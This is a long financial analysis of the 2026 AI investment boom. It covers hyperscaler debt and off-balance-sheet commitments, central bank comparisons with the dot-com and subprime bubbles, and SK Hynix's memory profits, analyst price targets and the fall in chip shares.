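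Past profits can also be misleading. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November that chipmakers often finance the cloud companies and AI developers that buy their chips. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales paid for with its own money. Such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both sides, the ECB wrote, as quoted in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the late 1990s, telecom-equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent customers the money to buy their equipment.

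Alphabet and Amazon also record a gain when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. These gains increase their reported profits without bringing in money from customers, and could reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

### Who pays for the investment

The companies that built the fiber-optic networks of the 1990s often had no other business to fall back on when they could not repay their debts. WorldCom, one of the largest, owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. This weakness was not visible in averages for the wider technology, media and telecom sector. According to Amundi, debt made up only 20.6% of the sector's capital in March 2000, down from 30.8% at the end of 1996, because the total included companies with little debt, such as Microsoft.

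The AI portfolio's average debt also fell, from 35.1% of capital at the end of 2022 to 24.6% in March 2026. Amundi's paper nevertheless lists a "sudden increase in the gearing ratio" (debt relative to capital) among the main risks. But its tables suggest that the problem was capital expenditure, which rose from 6.8% of AI companies' assets to 8.6% over the same period, while TMT companies' spending fell from 10.5% to 6.4% between 1996 and March 2000.

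AI companies paid for the early part of the boom from their own profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that they would turn increasingly to debt. The paper, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described the risks to the wider economy as moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets.

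Lenders and shareholders can disagree without either being wrong. A lender receives at most the loan and the interest, however well AI does, while a shareholder's gain has no limit. A wider range of possible outcomes can therefore make shares more attractive and loans less so.

The borrowing then grew quickly. IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, lists a $30 billion bond sale by Meta in October 2025, a $25 billion sale by Alphabet the next month, and two sales by Oracle that raised $48 billion by February 2026. Investors placed orders for $125 billion of Meta's bonds and accepted a yield on the 30-year bond only 0.98 percentage points above that of US government debt.

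The Bank of England estimated in late November that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of bonds to fund AI in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this was more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

### Commitments outside the balance sheet

Bonds are only part of what these companies have promised to pay. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data center, and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it for $1 billion a year for 15 years. The developer's lenders rely on the hyperscaler's payments. But under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the data center comes into use.

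Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana is financed in a similar way. Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, owns 80% of the joint venture behind it, which keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Lichtenberg reports that the project's bonds yield 6.58%, about a percentage point more than Meta paid on 30-year bonds issued in its own name around the same time.

Three central banks counted these promises in November 2026, each in a different way:

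| Central bank | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | More than $4 trillion | Commitments outside the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic |
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Leases that had not begun, contracts that require payment even without use, and guarantees of an asset's later value, at seven technology companies |
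| Bank of England | Slightly more than $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' existing debt plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

The Bank of England's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It includes existing debt and the ECB's figure does not, so the two totals agree less closely than they seem to.

None of these totals is the same as $4 trillion of debt due now, because payments under long leases are spread over many years, the companies receive computing power in return, and they may never have to honour some of the guarantees. But the commitments are hard to cancel if demand for AI disappoints. Amundi's figure of 24.6% for debt leaves out most of these commitments, so it understates what AI companies owe.

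### The ECB changes its comparison

In November 2025, Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, called valuations "very high" but said the situation was not directly comparable with the dot-com bubble because companies were healthier, according to *ECB warns on stretched AI valuations and sovereign debt risks*. A year later, the ECB wrote that technology companies' rapid turn to borrowing recalled both the dot-com boom and the subprime bubble, Lichtenberg reported.

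The subprime comparison refers to the American mortgage lending that led to the financial crisis of 2008. Citigroup had kept investments off its balance sheet in separate vehicles, and in 2007 it had to take $49 billion of them back. The ECB feared a slower version of this, in which disappointing earnings force technology companies to recognize the debts behind their data centers on their own balance sheets, and their credit ratings fall.

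The ECB also saw similarities to the late 1990s in credit ratings that bond investors may not trust and in loans that last longer than the equipment they pay for. *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (Cailian Press, 2026) adds that the ECB expected such lending to lead to overcapacity and credit losses even if AI transforms the economy. Lending for fiber-optic networks had the same result in the 1990s.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo, was less worried. Slok (2026) argued in a paper for the ECB's annual forum that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds were supplying much of the money. Unlike bank depositors, who can withdraw their money overnight, these investors can wait decades for repayment, so a data center that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund well.

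A data center building may last 20 years, but its chips become outdated much sooner. Slok's employer also earns money from this kind of lending. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) points out that banks provide credit lines to the vehicles that own the data centers, so trouble there could reach banks too.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. It also said the British financial system had so far coped well with repeated swings in expectations for AI companies' earnings. Share prices were still high on some measures despite the autumn's falls, by the Hong Kong Economic Journal's account.

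Hyperscalers are much stronger borrowers than WorldCom was, because they can repay their debts with income from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. This income protects their lenders better than it protects SK Hynix, whose orders would fall if hyperscalers built fewer data centers to save cash for their creditors.

### Bank of America's Bubble Risk Indicator

Bank of America's Bubble Risk Indicator measures only how prices behave, combining an asset's gains, volatility, momentum and fragility, meaning its tendency to make sudden large moves. It is based on the idea that prices usually swing less when they rise steadily, but late in a bubble large gains and large swings tend to occur together. If two markets both rise 60% in a year, one by gaining 4% every month and the other by repeatedly jumping 20% and dropping 10%, the second looks more like a bubble.

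In December 2025 the indicator flagged KOSPI, along with American shares linked to nuclear power and quantum computing. investingLive reported much lower readings for the S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and the largest American technology companies. KOSPI had risen about 75% that year with sharp swings, while the S&P 500 had returned 17.4%. Two chipmakers dominated the Korean index, so it moved almost in step with their shares, whereas losses in one part of the S&P 500 often offset gains in another.

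Bank of America thought American AI shares could rise further in 2026 but did not consider them safe. It took the calm readings as a sign that the shares might be at an earlier stage of a boom. It compared the Nasdaq's rise since ChatGPT's release with its rise after the release of the Netscape web browser. The browser came out in December 1994, so on that timetable July 2026 corresponds to July 1998, the date BNP Paribas also chose. If the count starts from Netscape's stock market listing in August 1995, July 2026 corresponds to March 1999.

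The warning about KOSPI was right about the danger but little help in deciding when to sell. The index ended 2025 at about 4,200 and roughly doubled by June 2026. After the crash of 28 July, it was still more than 40% higher than when the indicator flagged it, so someone who sold on the warning would have had more money by holding through the crash.

### A fall with or without a bubble

In August, ECB economists Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) gave a reason in *The AI boom* to expect a fall even if investors had priced AI shares sensibly. American share prices were close to their record relative to average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. The economists thought a correction was "likely", though this was their own view and not the ECB's.

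Their argument builds on work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. When a technology is new, nobody knows how much its leading companies will earn. Shareholders can lose only what they paid but could gain many times as much, so a high price can be reasonable. A failure would hurt only a few companies, so investors can also spread the risk by owning other assets.

If the technology spreads through the economy, a failure would hurt almost everyone, so owning other shares gives little protection. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk. Suppose a share earns $5 a year and investors want a return of 5%, so they pay $100. If earnings rise to $6 but investors now want 8%, the price falls to $75, and shareholders lose a quarter of their money even though earnings rose.

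The other explanation is that overconfident investors push prices too high, and shares fall when that confidence fades. Andersson and colleagues expected a sharper drop in that case. They argued that because shares eventually fall under both explanations, policymakers should prepare without waiting to learn whether AI shares are in a bubble.

The forecast is hard to fault partly because it has no deadline, and shares nearly always fall at some point. The examples of railways, electricity, radio and the internet are also famous because their booms ended badly. Andersson and colleagues acknowledged that valuations could be much higher in the future, even after a correction. More usefully, they warned that central banks and governments had less room than after the dot-com crash to respond to a fall by cutting interest rates or increasing spending.

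### Which date fits best

Valuations and AI companies' weight in the S&P 500 suggest that 2026 resembles 1998, while the three-year gain in AI shares suggests 1999 or early 2000. Interest rates also suggest the later period. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reported that major central banks were raising rates again in 2026. The share sales of June and July are further evidence of a later stage. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB thought the wave of large listings could signal "late-cycle exuberance".

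Falling valuations and rapid profit growth fit neither 1998 nor 2000. The off-balance-sheet debts more closely resemble those of 2007, though telecom companies' borrowing was also a serious weakness in 2000. On the American evidence alone, 2026 resembles 1998 somewhat more than 2000, but that judgment depends heavily on profits that had not yet been through a downturn.

No measure identifies a market top, because investors learn how high the measure can go only after the boom has ended. By the end of 1998, technology, media and telecom (TMT) companies' share of the S&P 500 had risen seven percentage points in a year, and their average price-earnings ratio had risen by more than 40%. Anyone who sold for those reasons missed a further gain of about 71% by 10 March 2000. The ratio eventually peaked at 54.3, but prices didn't have to fall at that level, and another boom could end at 35 or 70.

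Booms also end because of events that these measures don't capture. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions two that the ECB considered possible: difficulty raising money and competition from cheaper AI models.

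## Were chip shares cheap, or were memory profits at their peak?

SK Hynix's operating profit (profit before interest, tax and investment gains) rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but its Seoul shares lost about half their value between July, when the ADRs were priced, and late November. Some analysts thought the shares had fallen too far for a sound business. Others expected profits to fall from 2028, in which case the shares only looked cheap.

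### The case for a correction

Vivek Arya, who covers chip companies for Bank of America, called July's fall in chip shares a reset. The American market strategist Ed Yardeni thought the shares were selling at a discount. On this view, investors were paying less for each dollar of profit, but profits were still growing.

Some of the July selling also had little to do with memory chips. 张 mentions in *大摩Shawn Kim“空转多”* the collapse of foreign hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to bet on AI, and small Korean investors who had to sell shares they had bought on credit. Such forced sales are weak evidence of a company's prospects.

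Korean brokers were very optimistic just before the fall. Lee reported on 10 July that Daishin Securities had raised its target price for SK Hynix from 3.4 million to 3.9 million won, while KB Securities had a target of 4.2 million. These targets were 79% and 93% above that day's share price of 2.18 million won. Kim Dong-won, KB's head of research, expected HBM prices to more than double in 2027.

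Shawn Kim, who leads Morgan Stanley's technology research in Asia and Europe, took the same side in August, even though his warnings about memory had earned him the nickname "grim reaper" of Korean chips. He described the July fall as a small ripple in an AI supercycle and thought the worst was nearly over. Memory shares cost only about three times the next year's expected profit, and he expected Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits to grow by 25% to 50% in 2027.

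In October, Arya said that Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron traded at about 13 times expected earnings. Cisco, a maker of internet equipment, had traded at more than 100 times expected earnings at the dot-com peak in 2000, and in a range that included 13 times after the crash. That made it hard to argue that the three chip companies were still in a bubble, provided their profits held up.

Arya's employer had a business interest in SK Hynix. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan arranged the company's share sale, and Morgan Stanley was the only leading bank left out, according to 华尔街见闻's *被SK海力士踢出局，“韩国芯片唱空专业户”大摩在韩快混不下去了* (2026). Some of Morgan Stanley's staff in Seoul wondered whether the bank was left out because of Kim's reports. Analysts at all these banks therefore had some reason to write favorably about memory companies.

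### Why memory shares look cheapest near a peak

In early July, SK Hynix traded at 6.8 times expected profit. At the same share price, the ratio would be 13.6 if that profit halved and about 27 if it fell by three-quarters.

Investors know that memory profits swing, so they pay less for each dollar of profit in a boom. In a slump they pay more, and keep their shares even when profits have almost vanished, because they expect a recovery. SK Hynix made a loss in 2023, so it had no meaningful price-earnings ratio, but anyone who refused to buy for that reason missed the rally that followed.

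Morgan Stanley made this argument in an October report, when Samsung and SK Hynix traded at three to four times forward earnings. 李 (2026), in *大摩：存储股在周期顶部往往看似最便宜，但也最危险*, cites the bank's figures for earlier cycles, in which memory shares peaked about four months before profits in 2008 and 2012 and about eight months before in 2018.

If those gaps held after SK Hynix's share price peaked in June 2026, profits would peak between October 2026 and February 2027. But the company and most analysts expected profits to keep growing through 2027. If they were right, shares had started falling a year or more before profits, much earlier than in the past three cycles. Either investors had sold too soon or they had good reason to doubt the forecasts.

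Analysts had raised their forecasts of Asian memory companies' profits per share by an average of 432% since September 2025, to more than five times their earlier level, and they could also cut them quickly.

The problem is less serious for Nvidia and Broadcom, which pay other companies to make their chips and so don't bear the cost of idle factories when orders drop. But they sell largely to the same customers as memory makers, so a cut in data-center spending would reduce the forecasts behind all three companies' ratios.

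### Record profits that depended on price

SK Hynix's results for 2026, in trillions of won, were as follows:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating profit ÷ revenue | Operating profit analysts had expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.6 | 37.6 | 72% | |
| Second | 79.3 | 60.5 | 76% | 64.0 |
| Third | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% | 77.0 |

Second-quarter profit was larger than profit for all of 2025 but 5% below the forecast, Choi (2026) reported on 29 July in *SK hynix Reports Record-High 2Q Operating Profit of 60.5 Trillion Won*. S&P Global (2026) attributed the revenue shortfall to weaker DRAM sales than analysts had expected. Three months later the company beat the forecast by 8%, and its shares rose 10.9% that day. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) attributes the company's growth to HBM4, server memory and solid-state drives for data centers.

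Operating profit grew by about 23 trillion won in both the second and third quarters, but the growth rate fell from 61% to 38% because the third quarter started from a higher base. Investors who had bought the shares because the company's profits were accelerating could be disappointed even by a record profit.

About 90% of SK Hynix's extra revenue in the third quarter became operating profit, which is possible only when prices are rising. With operating costs unchanged at 21.3 trillion won, selling the same chips for 20% less would have reduced the quarter's profit by 25%, and selling them for 40% less would have halved it.

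Price-earnings ratios normally use net profit, but SK Hynix's net profit was a poor guide in 2026. It was 93.9 trillion won in the second quarter, more than the company's revenue, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026). SK hynix (2026) then reported only 39.8 trillion for the third quarter, less than half its operating profit. Such swings come mostly from changes in the value of investments, probably including the company's stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. A ratio based on the second quarter's net profit would have made the shares look much cheaper than they were.

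By late October SK Hynix had completed a 40 trillion won buyback, about as much as it had raised by selling new shares in July. It had sold the new shares for the equivalent of about 2.25 million won each and probably paid less for most of those it bought back. In October the board approved another 20 trillion won of purchases. Managers who expected profits to collapse soon would have had good reason to keep the cash, but SK Hynix's managers were also under pressure from shareholders who had complained in July about low returns.

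### Memory's share of the cloud companies' budgets

Large cloud companies' spending plans are a better guide to future memory orders than a memory maker's past sales. In August the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expected these companies' capital expenditure to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would take up 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

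The forecast looks excellent for SK Hynix until one works out what it leaves for everything else. Suppose the cloud companies spent $100 in 2025:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | $198 | $297 |
| Memory | $93 | $202 |
| Processors, buildings, power and everything else | $105 | $95 |

Cloud companies' spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall by 9%. But new memory is little use without new processors and buildings. The companies would have to spend more in total than TrendForce expected, find ways to use less memory, or pay less for it.

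In October, SK Hynix gave a higher estimate of total spending, expecting cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by more than 60% in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). With growth of exactly 60%, a 68% share for memory would still leave slightly less for everything else than in 2026.

Some customers already seemed to be economizing on memory. Media reports suggested that Nvidia would use HBM stacks with eight layers of chips instead of twelve. SK Hynix's managers saw this as proof of a shortage, since a customer with a fixed amount of memory can equip more processors if each one gets a smaller stack. They also said that larger chips would make up for much of the reduction. Both points are reasonable, but the change also shows that customers can get by with less memory per processor when they have to.

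### Prices rose more slowly in the autumn

Large customers buy most memory at contract prices, negotiated with the makers for a period such as a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, contract prices for ordinary DRAM were almost three times as high as a year earlier. TrendForce expected them to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, so the rise was slowing sharply.

TrendForce forecast even slower price growth for 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Together with the increase forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, these would leave DRAM 19% to 51% more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Profits could therefore keep growing for a year, with most of the price increase coming in the first few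 months.

Customers still could not get all the memory they wanted, even as price growth slowed. Industry sources in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for other buyers after the makers had served data centers. It cannot refer to total output, because SK Hynix expected to ship roughly 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

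Smartphone production was already shrinking, and *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that expensive memory was hurting laptop sales, but that PC makers kept actively buying it because they feared a worse shortage in 2027. Such stockpiling can deepen the next slump.

The NAND market turned first. At the start of October, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By the end of November it had cut the forecast to 8% to 13%. It expected prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to decline for every type of NAND from the second quarter, 권 (2026) reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

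Chinese cloud companies had caused much of the change by cutting their orders for 2027. They could not get enough AI processors, already held large inventories of memory and were earning money from AI more slowly than they had hoped. Shawn Kim had pointed to similar problems in July, when companies that build NAND chips into finished drives held about 13 weeks of inventory, close to the pandemic peak of 15.

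The same Chinese companies also reduced their orders for server DRAM, but North American cloud companies quickly bought the supply they gave up. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports TrendForce's revised forecast that DRAM sales will reach $1.15 trillion in 2027, 69% more than in 2026. SK Hynix earned more than three-quarters of its revenue from DRAM early in 2026, so it could absorb a slump in NAND. But the DRAM shortage now depended more on a few American buyers.

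HBM prices were firmer because customers agree to them further in advance. By late October, SK Hynix had settled the price and quantity of its 2027 HBM supply with its main customers, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). The company said the new terms would significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which had become the more profitable of the two during the shortage. That supports KB's July forecast of a large rise in HBM prices, though SK Hynix did not publish the figures.

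### Agreements to buy memory for years ahead

Memory makers used the shortage to sign customers to long-term agreements. SK Hynix had about 10 at the end of July and 14 three months later. Most were for five years, and together they covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, and prices move with the market within an agreed range.

Suppose an agreement sets a range of $80 to $120 for a chip that now costs $100, and the customer pays a deposit of $20. If the market price rises to $150, the customer pays $120. If it falls to $65, the customer could save $15 by buying elsewhere but would lose the $20 deposit, so it keeps to the agreement. At $50 it would save $30, which is more than the deposit, so it has a reason to break the agreement.

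Such ranges limit both price increases and price falls. TrendForce found that in the fourth quarter they were already holding some sellers' increases for server DRAM below the market average. In a downturn, they would reduce the damage to profits. If market prices fell by 40% but the ranges limited the fall to 20% on half of SK Hynix's sales, its average price would fall by 30%. At its third-quarter costs, operating profit would then drop by 38% instead of by half.

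Goldman Sachs tested how strong these agreements were and concluded that ordinary DRAM would have to cost 32% to 54% less than the bank expected before customers had a real financial reason to break them (张, 2026, *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that its 26 agreements came with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, and that he didn't think customers would break them lightly.

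SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" until 2029. 박 (2026) points out in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* that this claim counted both signed agreements and purchases still under negotiation. The signed agreements are good evidence of demand in 2027 and 2028. The rest depends on what customers want and can afford when it is time to sign.

The same caution applies to the company's statement that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Customers may have inflated their requests, as investors probably did with their ADR orders.

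### New factories in Korea, the United States and China

SK Hynix's managers expected the shortage to last until 2030, while Samsung's expected it to last until 2028. Both forecasts depend on how quickly new factories add to supply. Several plants were due to open or expand before the end of the decade:

| Company | Plant | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X at Cheongju, at full capacity | End of 2026 |
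| SK Hynix | First production hall at Yongin | Early 2027 |
| Micron | First new plant in Boise, Idaho, first output | 2027 |
| Samsung | HBM plant at Onyang | June 2028 |
| Micron | Second new plant in Boise, building complete | Around the end of 2028 |
| Micron | First plant in New York state | 2030 |

SK Hynix also brought forward the completion of all four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033. It planned to spend about 54 trillion won on the second factory and a new NAND plant at Cheongju, and said its total capital spending would rise significantly in 2027.

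The company denied that building more factories had to lead to a glut. Its managers argued that memory output does not grow in proportion to the number of factories, because HBM takes more production steps and each new generation of chips is harder to shrink. They also planned to put up the buildings early but install the machines in stages, as demand required, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This reduces the risk, because an empty building costs much less than one full of machines.

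Limiting production works best if competitors do it too. When prices begin to slip, each maker still earns money on every extra chip and loses customers to its rivals if it produces less. SK Hynix was already losing market share in HBM. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix's share fell from 58% in the first quarter to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. The American broker Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix by the third quarter.

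CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker whose growth had worried investors in July, had even less reason to limit its expansion. It raised about $8.6 billion in a Shanghai share sale that month. Goldman expected its output to grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, reaching 2.7 times its 2025 level. The bank thought CXMT would have about 6% of the HBM market by 2028. Most of the pressure from its expansion would therefore fall on ordinary DRAM, the product that had driven SK Hynix's profits in 2026.

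Goldman predicted that DRAM supply would be 5.1% short of demand in 2027, the tightest market in fifteen years, and only 1.2% short in 2028. A forecast two years ahead can easily be wrong by more than 1.2%. If demand in 2028 turned out 2% lower than expected, the shortage would become a surplus.

### The November warnings

On 9 November, Shawn Kim's team at Morgan Stanley cut its target for SK Hynix from 2.6 million to 1.6 million won. Kim wrote that investors were worried about a "2028 profit cliff". On 22 November, Goldman cut its target from 3.5 million to 2 million won (Park, 2026, *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*).

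| Date | Broker | Old target, million won | New target, million won | Share price then, million won | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Daishin | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.18 | 79% |
| 10 July | KB Securities | | 4.2 | 2.18 | 93% |
| 9 November | Morgan Stanley | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.13 | 41% |
| 22 November | Goldman Sachs | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.09 | 84% |

Both banks still recommended the shares. Analysts had mostly lowered their price targets as the shares fell, so their reasons for the changes are more useful for judging the company than the targets themselves.

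Morgan Stanley had earlier assumed that DRAM makers would keep almost 60% of their revenue as profit until 2035. 证券时报's *全面下调，股市“吹哨人”突发警告* (2026) reports that the bank now expected an average of about 40% from 2029 to 2035, and only 32% for SK Hynix, close to the company's average for the past 15 years. Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts of profit per share for 2026 to 2028, because buybacks would leave fewer shares. It still cut its price target, because a share's value depends on many years of profit and the lower margins expected from 2029 outweighed the higher forecasts for the first three years.

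The bank also moved its forecast for about five gigawatts of planned American data centers from 2028 to 2029. It now expected annual additions of data-center capacity to grow by just 9% worldwide in 2028 and to fall by 4% in the United States. New memory supply would then arrive in the same year that demand slowed.

Goldman's forecast was milder than the size of its cut suggests. It expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028, leaving them 7% above their 2026 average, and NAND prices to end up 5% below theirs. *반도체 호시절도 내년까지* (김, 2026) reports that Goldman also lowered its forecast of SK Hynix's 2028 operating profit by 23%. Goldman expected the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027 and $237 billion in 2028, but the growth in 2028 would be too small to offset lower prices for ordinary memory.

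BNP Paribas, whose strategist had compared July 2026 to 1998, also became more cautious about memory shares. On 24 November it stopped recommending Micron and cut its price target from $1,700 to $775, according to *美光股价较高点腰斩* (张, 2026). The bank saw growing risks to the capacity that hyperscalers planned to add in 2028. If the bank was right, memory shares might miss the last stage of the boom that the 1998 comparison implies.

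Lee Min-hee, an analyst at the Korean broker BNK, made by far the gloomiest forecast. He predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that SK Hynix's profit would fall 86% in 2028, according to 快科技's *AI泡沫要崩 2028内存大降价* (2026). The company's earnings have fallen that far before, from a strong profit in 2021 to a loss in 2023, but the fall he predicted would require customers to break many of the agreements they had just signed.

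Such warnings have a mixed record. Kim's August 2021 report, "Memory, Winter Is Coming", came shortly before a two-year downturn. In September 2024 he warned of an HBM glut, and Morgan Stanley later admitted it had misjudged SK Hynix's near-term results. Investors who sold on the 2024 warning and stayed out missed the rally of 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, Kim's colleague Joseph Moore, who covers American chip companies, thought the DRAM shortage could last until 2028.

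### How large a fall investors already expected

By November, Kim himself thought that the worst of the fall in valuations might be over. The chip index had fallen from 26.3 times forward earnings in June to 13.4, while analysts had raised their profit forecasts by 24%. The ratio matched the median low of earlier downturns. This is better evidence that chip shares were cheap than a low ratio for a memory maker alone, because the index includes many companies with steadier profits, though it still depends on the profit forecasts being accurate.

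One way to avoid relying on them is to calculate what profit would justify the share price. At 1.25 million won a share in early December, SK Hynix was worth roughly 880 trillion won. Four quarters like the third would bring in about 250 trillion won after tax, at an assumed 25% tax rate, so the shares cost about 3.5 times that profit. If investors thought a fair price was 12 times lasting annual profit, SK Hynix needed to earn only about 73 trillion won a year, around 70% less than its third-quarter pace.

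Investors had therefore allowed for a severe drop. Goldman reached a similar conclusion using a different method, calculating that investors had already priced in no growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its own forecast. For ordinary DRAM, that would mean about half the 2027 price.

But 73 trillion won is 70% more than the company earned in 2025, itself a record year. If profits returned to their 2025 level, the December price would be about 20 times earnings, which is expensive for a memory maker. The shares were cheap if AI had permanently raised demand for memory, even if demand settled well below its 2026 level, but not if the shortage accounted for nearly all of the increase in profits.

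### Record exports and OpenAI's missed target

South Korea exported a record $62.98 billion of chips in November, according to *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026). SK Hynix's shares rose 3.6% to 1,337,000 won on 3 December. The next day they fell 6.3% to 1,253,000 won, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter.

November's exports are strong evidence of demand that month, because customers took delivery of the chips. They are weaker evidence of how many chips customers wanted, because exports are measured by value and prices had risen enormously. They also reflect earlier orders, so if a cloud company had canceled its 2028 plans in November, that month's figure would not have changed.

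OpenAI's revenue is more relevant to future memory demand. 윤 (2026), in *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'*, puts its annualized revenue at $50 billion by the end of November, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion. The report attributed the shortfall to competition from Anthropic and a disappointing reception for OpenAI's model GPT-6.2. If customers merely switched to Anthropic, its data centers would need the memory that OpenAI's did not, and total demand would hardly change.

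The missing $12.5 billion is also less than 1% of the $1.57 trillion that TrendForce expected the world to spend on DRAM and NAND in 2027. The greater danger is to funding, because OpenAI relies on investors who expect fast growth. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin, warned that slower growth could make AI infrastructure harder to finance, and that demand for memory could fall if companies then built fewer data centers.

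In October 2025, OpenAI and SK Hynix signed a letter of intent for HBM. SK Hynix said OpenAI's request was more than twice the world's production capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A letter of intent normally does not oblige the customer to buy, and OpenAI would need far more than $50 billion a year from customers or investors to order that much.

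## When each price peaked, and what followed

The chip index, which tracks 30 large US-listed chip companies, set its record close on 22 June 2026, 18 days before SK Hynix's ADRs began trading. The KOSPI and SK Hynix's Seoul shares peaked on the same day. The ADR and the Nasdaq Composite reached their highest closes after the listing. By early December all five were lower, by very different amounts:

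| | Record close | Date | Latest close | Below record | Rise needed to regain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | 14,634.72 | 22 June | 9,438.71 (30 November) | 35.5% | 55% |
| KOSPI | 9,114.55 | 22 June | 5,241.55 (4 December) | 42% | 74% |
| SK Hynix in Seoul, won | about 2.9 million | 22 June | 1,253,000 (4 December) | 57% | about 130% |
| SK Hynix ADR | $198.63 | 9 September | $132.32 (4 December) | 33% | 50% |
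| Nasdaq Composite | about 27,600 | October | 24,187 (4 December) | 12% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are larger than those in the column before it because the rise starts from a lower price. A $100 investment that falls 35.5%, to $64.50, must then gain 55% to get back to $100.

The chip index's figures come from *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). The Nasdaq's record is estimated from TNW's report that the index closed at 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October peak. Xinhua reported the close on 4 December.

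The Seoul share's record is also an estimate. A headline listed in 每日经济新闻's *SK海力士美股再创新高 日内涨幅约5%* (2026) dates it to 22 June, when the share rose 5.61%. Morningstar's *SK Hynix stock surges in US IPO* reported that the share had fallen 25% in the three weeks before the listing. It closed at 2.18 million won on listing day, so it must have fallen from about 2.9 million. On 24 June, SK Hynix set a maximum price of 2.55 million won a share for its sale. If the company used the previous day's price, which followed a one-day fall of 12.47%, the share was also at about 2.9 million won before that fall.

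Goldman Sachs's basket of memory shares also turned down in June. The chip index had doubled from its end-2025 level by 22 June, then lost just over two-thirds of that gain. On 30 November it was still 33% higher than at the end of 2025.

### The chip index's fall in July

The chip index was still about 3% below its record at the end of June. It then lost 20.6% in July, its worst month since October 2008. According to 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026), it closed at least 4% higher or lower on nearly half of the month's trading days.

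Investors had begun to doubt that the big technology companies could keep increasing their spending on AI. They also worried about growing competition among chipmakers and about freely available AI models that need less computing power. Some were simply taking profits on shares that had doubled, tripled or quadrupled since January.

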